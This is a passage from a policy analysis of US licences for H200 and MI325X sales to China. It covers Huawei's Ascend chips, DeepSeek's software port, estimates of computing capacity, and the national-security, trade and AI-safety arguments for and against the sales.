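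Huang's argument is stronger over several years. A company that is sure of selling everything it makes can charge more, borrow more easily and order new equipment earlier. SMIC also learns to reduce defects as it makes more wafers. But the US controls on chip-making equipment slow this process, and McGuire credits those controls, not the restrictions on Nvidia's sales, with holding Huawei back. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that even the equipment controls can at best slow Huawei and SMIC's efforts to build an alternative.

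### What it costs to leave Nvidia's software

Most AI developers describe a model in a general framework such as PyTorch and never write instructions for a chip directly. The framework calls a ready-made routine, or kernel, for each kind of calculation. On Nvidia's chips, those kernels run on CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia launched in 2007 and that works only on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia and its customers have spent nearly two decades making CUDA kernels fast and reliable. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer and has far fewer users.

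A company that moves a model to Ascend chips has to:

1. Run the model through Huawei's version of the framework and find the calculations that fail or run slowly.
2. Write new kernels for those calculations, fitted to the chip's memory and processing units.
3. Rewrite the software that passes data between chips, because Huawei uses its own links.
4. Check that the model still gives the same answers, since small differences in rounding can build up.

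Writing new kernels mostly takes the time of scarce engineers, and the company loses speed until the new kernels are as good as the old ones. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60% as well as the H100. The 910C has 80% of the H100's TPP, so about a quarter of its theoretical speed was lost to weaker software or hardware.

DeepSeek has now done much of this work and given it away. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its main software components, including TileLang, a language in which engineers can write a kernel once and then adapt it to different chips. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a digest of brokers' notes, says that an important DeepSeek routine now reaches 98.5% of the Ascend hardware's peak speed. Other Chinese developers can copy the code, so each later move should take less work than the first.

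Past sales still keep developers tied to Nvidia. In August 2026, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* described new work to make a 1.6-trillion-parameter model run well on H20s, because many companies still used them. A customer who bought an H20 in early 2025 will probably need Nvidia-compatible software for years, and engineers who improve that software have less time to work on Huawei's.

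The tie with DeepSeek also benefits Nvidia's engineers. The investor Kai-Fu Lee recalled that Huang once visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice, and they suggested ways to fix a data-transfer bottleneck in Nvidia's chips, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026). Huawei now gets more of that advice.

But DeepSeek helped Huawei even though it had access to Nvidia's chips. Chinese officials reportedly told DeepSeek in July 2026 that it could buy some H200s, and two months later DeepSeek released its software for Huawei's Ascend chips. A large developer can support both kinds of chip, and has good reason to when either government may cut off its supply. Sacks's argument fits smaller companies better, because they can rarely afford to maintain two versions of their software.

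### Running models is not the same as training them

DeepSeek announced on 1 December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

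These are good speeds for users, but the first doesn't measure how fast the chips read new text. The system handled 98,000 tokens of input in a quarter of a second, but it had already processed most of that text, such as the earlier part of a long conversation, and could reuse the stored results.

Total output per chip is less impressive. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) gives the 950DT's speed as a percentage of an unnamed competitor's:

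- 94% when generating a single answer with few users;
- 42% for total output when generating many answers;
- 33% for total output when reading prompts.

An operator would need about 2,400 Ascend chips to generate as much text as 1,000 of the competing chips, and 3,000 to process as many prompts. The competing chip is probably one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, since DeepSeek's software also supports those.

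中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) reports that an Ascend chip earns 117.9 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, compared with 318.1 on the other platform, and calls this a cost advantage. But both figures are revenue, so the Ascend is the worse investment unless it costs less than 37% as much per hour to buy and run.

Training a model requires more reliable chips than running one. When a company runs a finished model, it can spread users over many separate groups of chips, so a fault in one group affects only some users. In training, thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks and must regularly synchronise. One faulty chip can halt the whole run, and a subtle rounding error can spoil it without anyone noticing for days. McGuire describes Ascend chips as substantially less reliable than Nvidia's, which is a much bigger problem for training than for running models.

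DeepSeek's announcement therefore does not show that Chinese companies can do without American chips. Li (2026) made the same distinction in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027, which is plausible given how much software the company has already moved.

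Even so, using Ascend chips only to run models helps, because it frees Nvidia chips for training. Brokers expect Chinese companies to divide the work this way.

### Separating Washington's effect from Beijing's

Both governments cut Nvidia's sales, but not always at the same time. The order of events gives some idea of which one mattered more.

| Period | Washington | Beijing | Main limit on Nvidia |
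|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to April 2025 | Barred the best chips, allowed weaker ones | Encouraged domestic chips | US performance limits |
| April to July 2025 | Stopped the H20 | No new public barrier until the end of July | US licence requirement |
| August to December 2025 | Licensed the H20 | Told companies not to buy it | Chinese guidance |
| January to November 2026 | Licensed the H200, barred Blackwell | Approved small H200 imports | Beijing for the H200, Washington for Blackwell |

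The effect of US policy is clearest in the second period. Sales of the H20 fell from $4.6 billion in a quarter to nothing while Chinese companies were increasing their orders. Some of that demand must have moved to Huawei and its domestic competitors.

Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to about 500,000 in the second, if the two sets of figures are comparable. They then grew much more slowly, to 572,000. The largest increase followed both the American letter in April and the Chinese warnings that summer, so the totals cannot show which mattered more. Chips also take several months to make, so Huawei must have started many of the chips it shipped that autumn before Beijing's warnings, and some before the American letter.

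Beijing's import restrictions were Huawei's main protection from the H200 in 2026. By May, BIS had approved the export of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips, slightly more than Huawei's output for the half-year, and each has about twice the TPP of an Ascend 950DT. Beijing let in only a small share of them. If it had admitted them all, Huawei would probably still have sold its chips, but at lower prices and to customers with less reason to rewrite their software for them.

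Beijing's refusal of the chips suggests that it takes the lock-in argument seriously. Brookings quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who writes that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives". Sacks may therefore be right about the effect of sales but wrong to expect Beijing to allow them.

McGuire's own explanation has held up less well. He wrote in December 2025 that China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. Washington then offered much better ones, and Beijing restricted those too. Beijing could still be holding out for Blackwell, but a lasting wish to protect domestic chip makers is a simpler explanation.

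China's support for its own chip makers also began well before the AI chip controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019. Brookings compares chips to card payments, where China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market for years while its own network, UnionPay, grew. It did this even though Washington was not withholding their services. Mastercard processed its first domestic payment in China only in 2024.

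American policy may still have made a difference. Chinese internet companies kept buying Nvidia's chips until they no longer could, despite years of encouragement to buy Chinese ones. Brookings argues that Chinese officials also learned from Washington's reversals on the H20 not to depend on the H200. Beijing's policy is therefore partly a response to how Washington changed its rules, and a stable licence for a weaker chip might have kept more of the market for Nvidia.

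Studies of individual companies can compare those that a control affected with those that it did not. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors, does this using records of which American companies supplied which Chinese ones. After Washington put a Chinese customer under export controls, its American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits and employment fell. Crosignani and his co-authors found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with others in the United States or friendly countries.

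That supports Huang's complaint about the cost to American sellers. But the study covers controls on named companies, not licences for AI chips, and its main results concern the suppliers. To measure the effect on Chinese chip makers, researchers would need to compare companies whose products compete directly with the H20 to those whose products do not, before and after April 2025. Beijing's warnings followed within four months, so even that comparison would include only a short period when Washington was acting alone.

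## Judging the effect on US national security

Chinese chip makers cannot meet demand, so an H200 that reaches a Chinese company mostly adds to its computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Critics of the sales, including McGuire, Pottinger and the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, say that this endangers the United States. Their case needs four claims to be true:

1. Chinese developers could do more if they had more computing power.
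2. The licensed chips would add a meaningful amount.
3. Some of that would help China's armed forces, its intelligence services or its most advanced AI models.
4. What the United States gains from the sales does not make up for this.

### Are Chinese developers short of computing power?

Several Chinese AI developers say that limited access to computing power holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek admitted in its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model that the model had less world knowledge than the best American ones because the company had trained it with less computing power. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's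 computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations that month.

Chinese companies have reasons to exaggerate a shortage of AI chips. A shortage gives them an excuse for a weaker product, and complaining about it might persuade Washington to relax the rules. Their spending is better evidence than their complaints. Asking prices for H200 servers on China's unofficial market roughly tripled in a year, which would not happen if buyers had all the chips they needed.

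The gap in data centre capacity is also large. In November 2026 Cottier and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the site could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales over time to judge which chips the site used. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and the top of the range is about 12%. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

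The best argument on the other side comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and strongly supports chip controls. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks at a third of its peak speed. China therefore already has enough chips in one place to match the training runs behind most of those models, if its engineers can keep the Ascend chips working reliably.

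But the final training run uses only a small part of a leading developer's computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, or less than 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest goes on serving customers, trial runs and the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. AI systems that do this research also need chips. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as such systems do more of it, even without much larger training runs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

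Defenders of the sales can point out that Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones with far fewer chips. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts attribute this partly to greater efficiency. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers are also pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of their limited access to chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

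The lag may be short partly because matching existing models costs less than developing better ones. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on the output of American models, a technique called distillation. Distillation can help a developer catch up but does little to help it overtake. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to nine months, and links this to a crackdown on distillation as well as to export controls.

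The first claim therefore looks right, but in a narrower form than critics often give it. A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a Chinese company can run before training a model and how many people can use the model afterwards, but it probably doesn't stop the company from training one very good model.

### What the approved chips add up to

The licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released make it possible to add up the TPP of the chips BIS had approved by 11 May 2026:

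- H200: 579,868 × 15,824 = 9.18 billion
- MI325X: 300,000 × 20,918 = 6.28 billion
- Total: 15.45 billion

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the total equals about 976,000 H100s. Researchers often use the H100 as a unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed at 8 bits by the H100's, which gives the same answer as TPP for these chips.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Source of the estimate |
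|---|---:|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | Cottier and Bye |
| Licensed Nvidia chips sold by 25 October 2026 | at most 122,000 | Nvidia's revenue, at $27,000 a chip |
| Huawei 910B and 910C chips sold by March 2026 | about 880,000 | Epoch AI's sales estimates |
| Licensed chips approved by May 2026 | about 976,000 | House records |
| Computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, 2026 | about 1,000,000 | ServerNews |
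| Colossus 2 | about 1,150,000 | Cottier and Bye |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China | at least 1,200,000 | SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts |
| Nvidia's output in one year | about 16,000,000 | Huawei's output × 25 |

The figure for Huawei's past sales counts a 910C as 0.76 of an H100, as Cottier and Bye do, and a 910B as about a third of one. The figure for rented computing comes from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The figure for Nvidia's output is based on Huawei's pace of about 1.1 million accelerators a year, an assumption that each equals about 0.6 of an H100, and Somala and Bye's estimate that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. This last figure could easily be wrong by a third.

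The approved chips look small next to American supply. They provide less computing power than Colossus 2, and Nvidia produces that much in about three weeks. This comparison is the strongest form of the administration's argument that the H200 is too old to matter, because it does not depend on the chip's quality.

The approved chips look much larger when compared with China's computing power. Huawei's chips, the restricted Nvidia chips and the rented computing in the table add up to about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. Other Chinese makers' chips and Nvidia's earlier legal sales would raise that total, so the approved chips would have added somewhat less than a third to it. If the United States has six times as much computing power as China, delivering all the approved chips would reduce that to about 4.6 times.

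The TPP total may overstate the approved chips' usable computing power, because AMD's chips provide 41% of it and developers usually get less of the theoretical speed out of AMD's chips than out of Nvidia's. But TPP also leaves out memory, the part that Huawei finds hardest to obtain. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The approved chips contain about 159 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 1.1 million of Huawei's 950DTs, which is as many accelerators as Huawei now ships in a year.

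The effect on a single company could also be large. If Alibaba ran its 75,000 approved H200s in one cluster at a third of their peak speed, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

### What actually arrived

The licensed chips that Nvidia had sold by 25 October 2026 have a total TPP of at most 1.9 billion, an eighth of what BIS had approved. They would raise the Chinese total of 3.1 million H100-equivalents by 4% and reduce the American lead from sixfold to about 5.8-fold. Any deliveries by AMD would add to this effect.

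ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received about 10,000 chips. A run of 10^26 operations would take nearly a year on that many, so the companies probably gained more from using them for smaller experiments or for serving customers.

On these numbers, the second claim is true of the chips Washington approved but mostly false of those China received. Beijing largely caused that gap, so it is little evidence that the American policy is safe. If about 600,000 H200s really are in storage in Hong Kong, Beijing could close most of the gap with one decision to allow imports, as long as the licences cover those chips and remain valid.

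### Comparing the forecasts with events

McGuire made the largest forecast. He concluded that US exports of three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and would help Chinese developers close the gap with American models. Companies asked to sell about that many chips, but Nvidia sold only about 4% of McGuire's number. His warning about unlimited sales still holds, because three million H200s would equal more than four years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate.

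CNAS had expected that exports at the cap it estimated would provide more than twice as much computing power as Chinese factories would make in 2026. The ratio is now closer to one and a half, because Huawei produces perhaps 650,000 H100-equivalents a year, some of them probably from chips that TSMC made.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, looks further ahead and compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In one scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers. In the other, his administration and Congress enforce strict limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The table shows the American lead in 2030.

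| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in both columns, but the gain is far greater if Chinese factories struggle. Huang's argument implies that the choice of policy determines how fast those factories expand. If controls drive China to expand quickly, and sales would have kept it slow, the United States has a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy, but with controls it also loses the revenue from sales.

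That is the strongest argument for selling, but it depends on sales having a large effect on Chinese manufacturing. Shortages of equipment and memory limit that manufacturing more than a lack of customers does. Strict enforcement would also give the US a larger lead sooner: 12-fold in 2027, compared with a peak of 7-fold under the deals.

Rhodium's strict scenario combines three policies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the H200 licences. A rough comparison suggests that the licences are the least important of the three. Before the November 2026 rule, ServerNews reported a forecast that Chinese companies would be renting the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s abroad by the end of 2027. With the restricted chips already in China included, the approved H200s and MI325Xs would make up about a fifth of the computing power reaching Chinese companies by these routes, and the chips Nvidia actually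 sold would make up 3%.

The US government has since moved towards enforcement, including through the November rule. Rhodium reports that the Commerce Department also added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November. The government has left the H200 licences in place.

### Chips for the armed forces

Chinese military bodies have bought American AI chips in small numbers for years. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 Georgetown University study by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues, identified 97 individual AI chips in the Chinese military's purchasing records. American companies such as Nvidia had designed nearly all of them. In January 2024 Reuters found tenders issued after the first export controls. Harbin Institute of Technology, a university under US sanctions for its military links, had bought six A100s, and a military unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s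 and one H100.

In October 2025, Reuters found patents and research papers in which Chinese military researchers described using A100s. The researchers may have bought the chips before the controls began. An analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, told Reuters that more military contractors were promising to use only domestic hardware, such as Huawei's chips.

According to a Fortune commentary that appears in ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion of restricted chips. That total does not separate the military's chips from the companies'. No public record appears to link a licensed H200 to a military user.

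Huang told CNN in July 2025 that China's armed forces would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. He also said that China already had plenty of computing power for military purposes. The tenders contradict his first claim, but the second is harder to rebut, because a laboratory that needs ten or even a thousand accelerators can get them from Huawei or smugglers. Refusing to license 75,000 chips for Alibaba would hardly affect such a laboratory.

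The same small numbers make a promise of civilian use very hard to check. A thousand H200s would be about 0.1% of the approved chips, and military software that finds vehicles in satellite photographs does much the same calculations as commercial software that finds products in pictures. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without some system of customer checks. Even good checks would face a legal obstacle, since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A company asked to help would probably not be free to tell BIS.

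China's armed forces may not need access to the chips. If a civilian company trains a model on licensed H200s and publishes it, a military researcher can download the model and run it on a few Huawei chips. The developer has not broken any promise in the January 2026 rule unless it also rents out computing. Reuters reported in June 2025 that a senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and had said the company's name appeared more than 150 times in military purchasing records.

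### Chips for the most advanced models

The chips would almost certainly help China's leading AI models, because the buyers include companies that make those models, such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

Chinese AI models can be dangerous even without a military customer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it banned their accounts. If the hackers had a Chinese model of the same quality, no American company could cut them off. But they were able to use Claude before the ban, which weakens the argument that a chip shortage in China keeps them from using capable AI.

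The effect of a better Chinese model on US security depends on whether a short lead in AI is valuable. Rhodium Group describes a disagreement over "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of export controls believe that the first country to fully automate AI research could pull far ahead, so the United States may have a limited time to use its advantage in computing power. On this view, allowing China even a modest increase in computing power at the wrong moment would be a serious mistake.

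Huang and others regard self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of AI. If they are right, its effects will spread gradually, and holding China back by a few months will bring a modest benefit each year but never a decisive one. The evidence doesn't settle whether they are right, but it favours caution about approving sales, because Washington can still approve a delayed H200 sale next year but cannot recover chips already sold.

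### What the United States gets in return

Licensed chips contributed about 2% of Nvidia's operating income in its best quarter for such sales, so for now they do little to fund American research. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that Washington should combine narrow restrictions with steady investment in innovation. Government investment of that kind would do more for research than the current sales. A better argument for the sales is that they could keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but Beijing restricts imports partly to prevent this.

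The remaining argument is that chip sales help the United States bargain with China. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which American factories need for magnets, and it showed in 2025 that it was willing to withhold them. The strongest version of this argument is that the sale of a few hundred thousand older chips is worth allowing to keep those supplies open. The return of the H20 in July 2025 fits this account, since it came while China was restoring magnet exports.

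The H200 is a weaker example of trading chip access for Chinese concessions. China suspended its newest limits on rare-earth exports after Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, more than five weeks before Trump approved the chip's sale to China. The approval may have helped to preserve that truce, but it is unclear what Beijing gave in return. Beijing also kept most of the chips out, which suggests that it placed little value on the concession.

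Renting AI chips to Chinese customers would give Washington more power than selling them. An American cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer during a dispute, whereas an H200 in Shanghai keeps working whatever Beijing does next. Rhodium's first scenario relies on this kind of access. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, instead urges the United States to export its computing power to the rest of the world but not to China.

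The sales may also make it harder to work with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose controls on chip-making machines do more to limit Huawei than the H200 licences do. Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the Dutch company ASML, said in September 2024 that American pressure on his industry looked increasingly economic in motive. The US government's 25% share of chip sales supports his suspicion. Malaysia and Singapore also have grounds to complain, since they now need licences partly because their chips might end up in China, while BIS itself has approved large sales to China. So far, harm to these relationships is mostly a risk, as neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government appears to have loosened its equipment controls in response.

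Frequent changes, like those to the H20's status in 2025, have done more visible harm. Each time Washington relaxes the rules, Chinese companies can build up stocks that they keep when it tightens them again, and the tightening gives Beijing another reason to support domestic chips. Alternating between the two policies therefore has some of the drawbacks of both. Rhodium considers this kind of muddled path the most likely outcome, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep the administration from committing to either policy.

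Policy reversals can help in a negotiation if they make threats believable. The administration published the November 2026 rule days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, which showed it was willing to tighten controls during a truce. But a threat works best when the other side knows how to avoid the threatened action, and Beijing could not easily learn that from the history of US controls on the H20.

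The present evidence supports the fourth claim more strongly than the defence of the sales. The gains were small or hard to identify. The harm was also small because few chips arrived, but the approvals allowed enough sales to do much more harm.

### Rivalry and cooperation on safety

Others object that the controls turn AI into a contest that endangers both countries. Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo made this argument in a January 2025 MIT Technology Review article, *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*. An accident with an advanced Chinese model could harm Americans too, so the United States wants Chinese developers to report failures and accept limits. They have less reason to do either if they believe Washington is trying to keep their country behind. Beijing has linked separate disputes before, suspending nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because the United States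 was selling weapons to Taiwan.

The US and China have still been able to cooperate with controls in force. In November 2024, two years after the first chip rules, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrow and required little of either side, so it is weak evidence about harder agreements, such as limits on AI training.

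Supporters of controls also argue that they make it easier for American companies to be cautious. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to the power of their models and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor the models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own data in response. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and continue at the same speed, American companies could pause for about seven months before losing their lead. Slowing China down would give them more time. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that a government considering slowing AI development must also secure restraint from China.

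Export controls alone can't secure that restraint for long, because Chinese chip production is growing. A lasting limit would need Beijing's agreement and a way for each country to count the other's chips. Licensed chips would be the easiest to count, since BIS has a record of the quantity and the buyer, which it lacks for smuggled chips and those Huawei makes.
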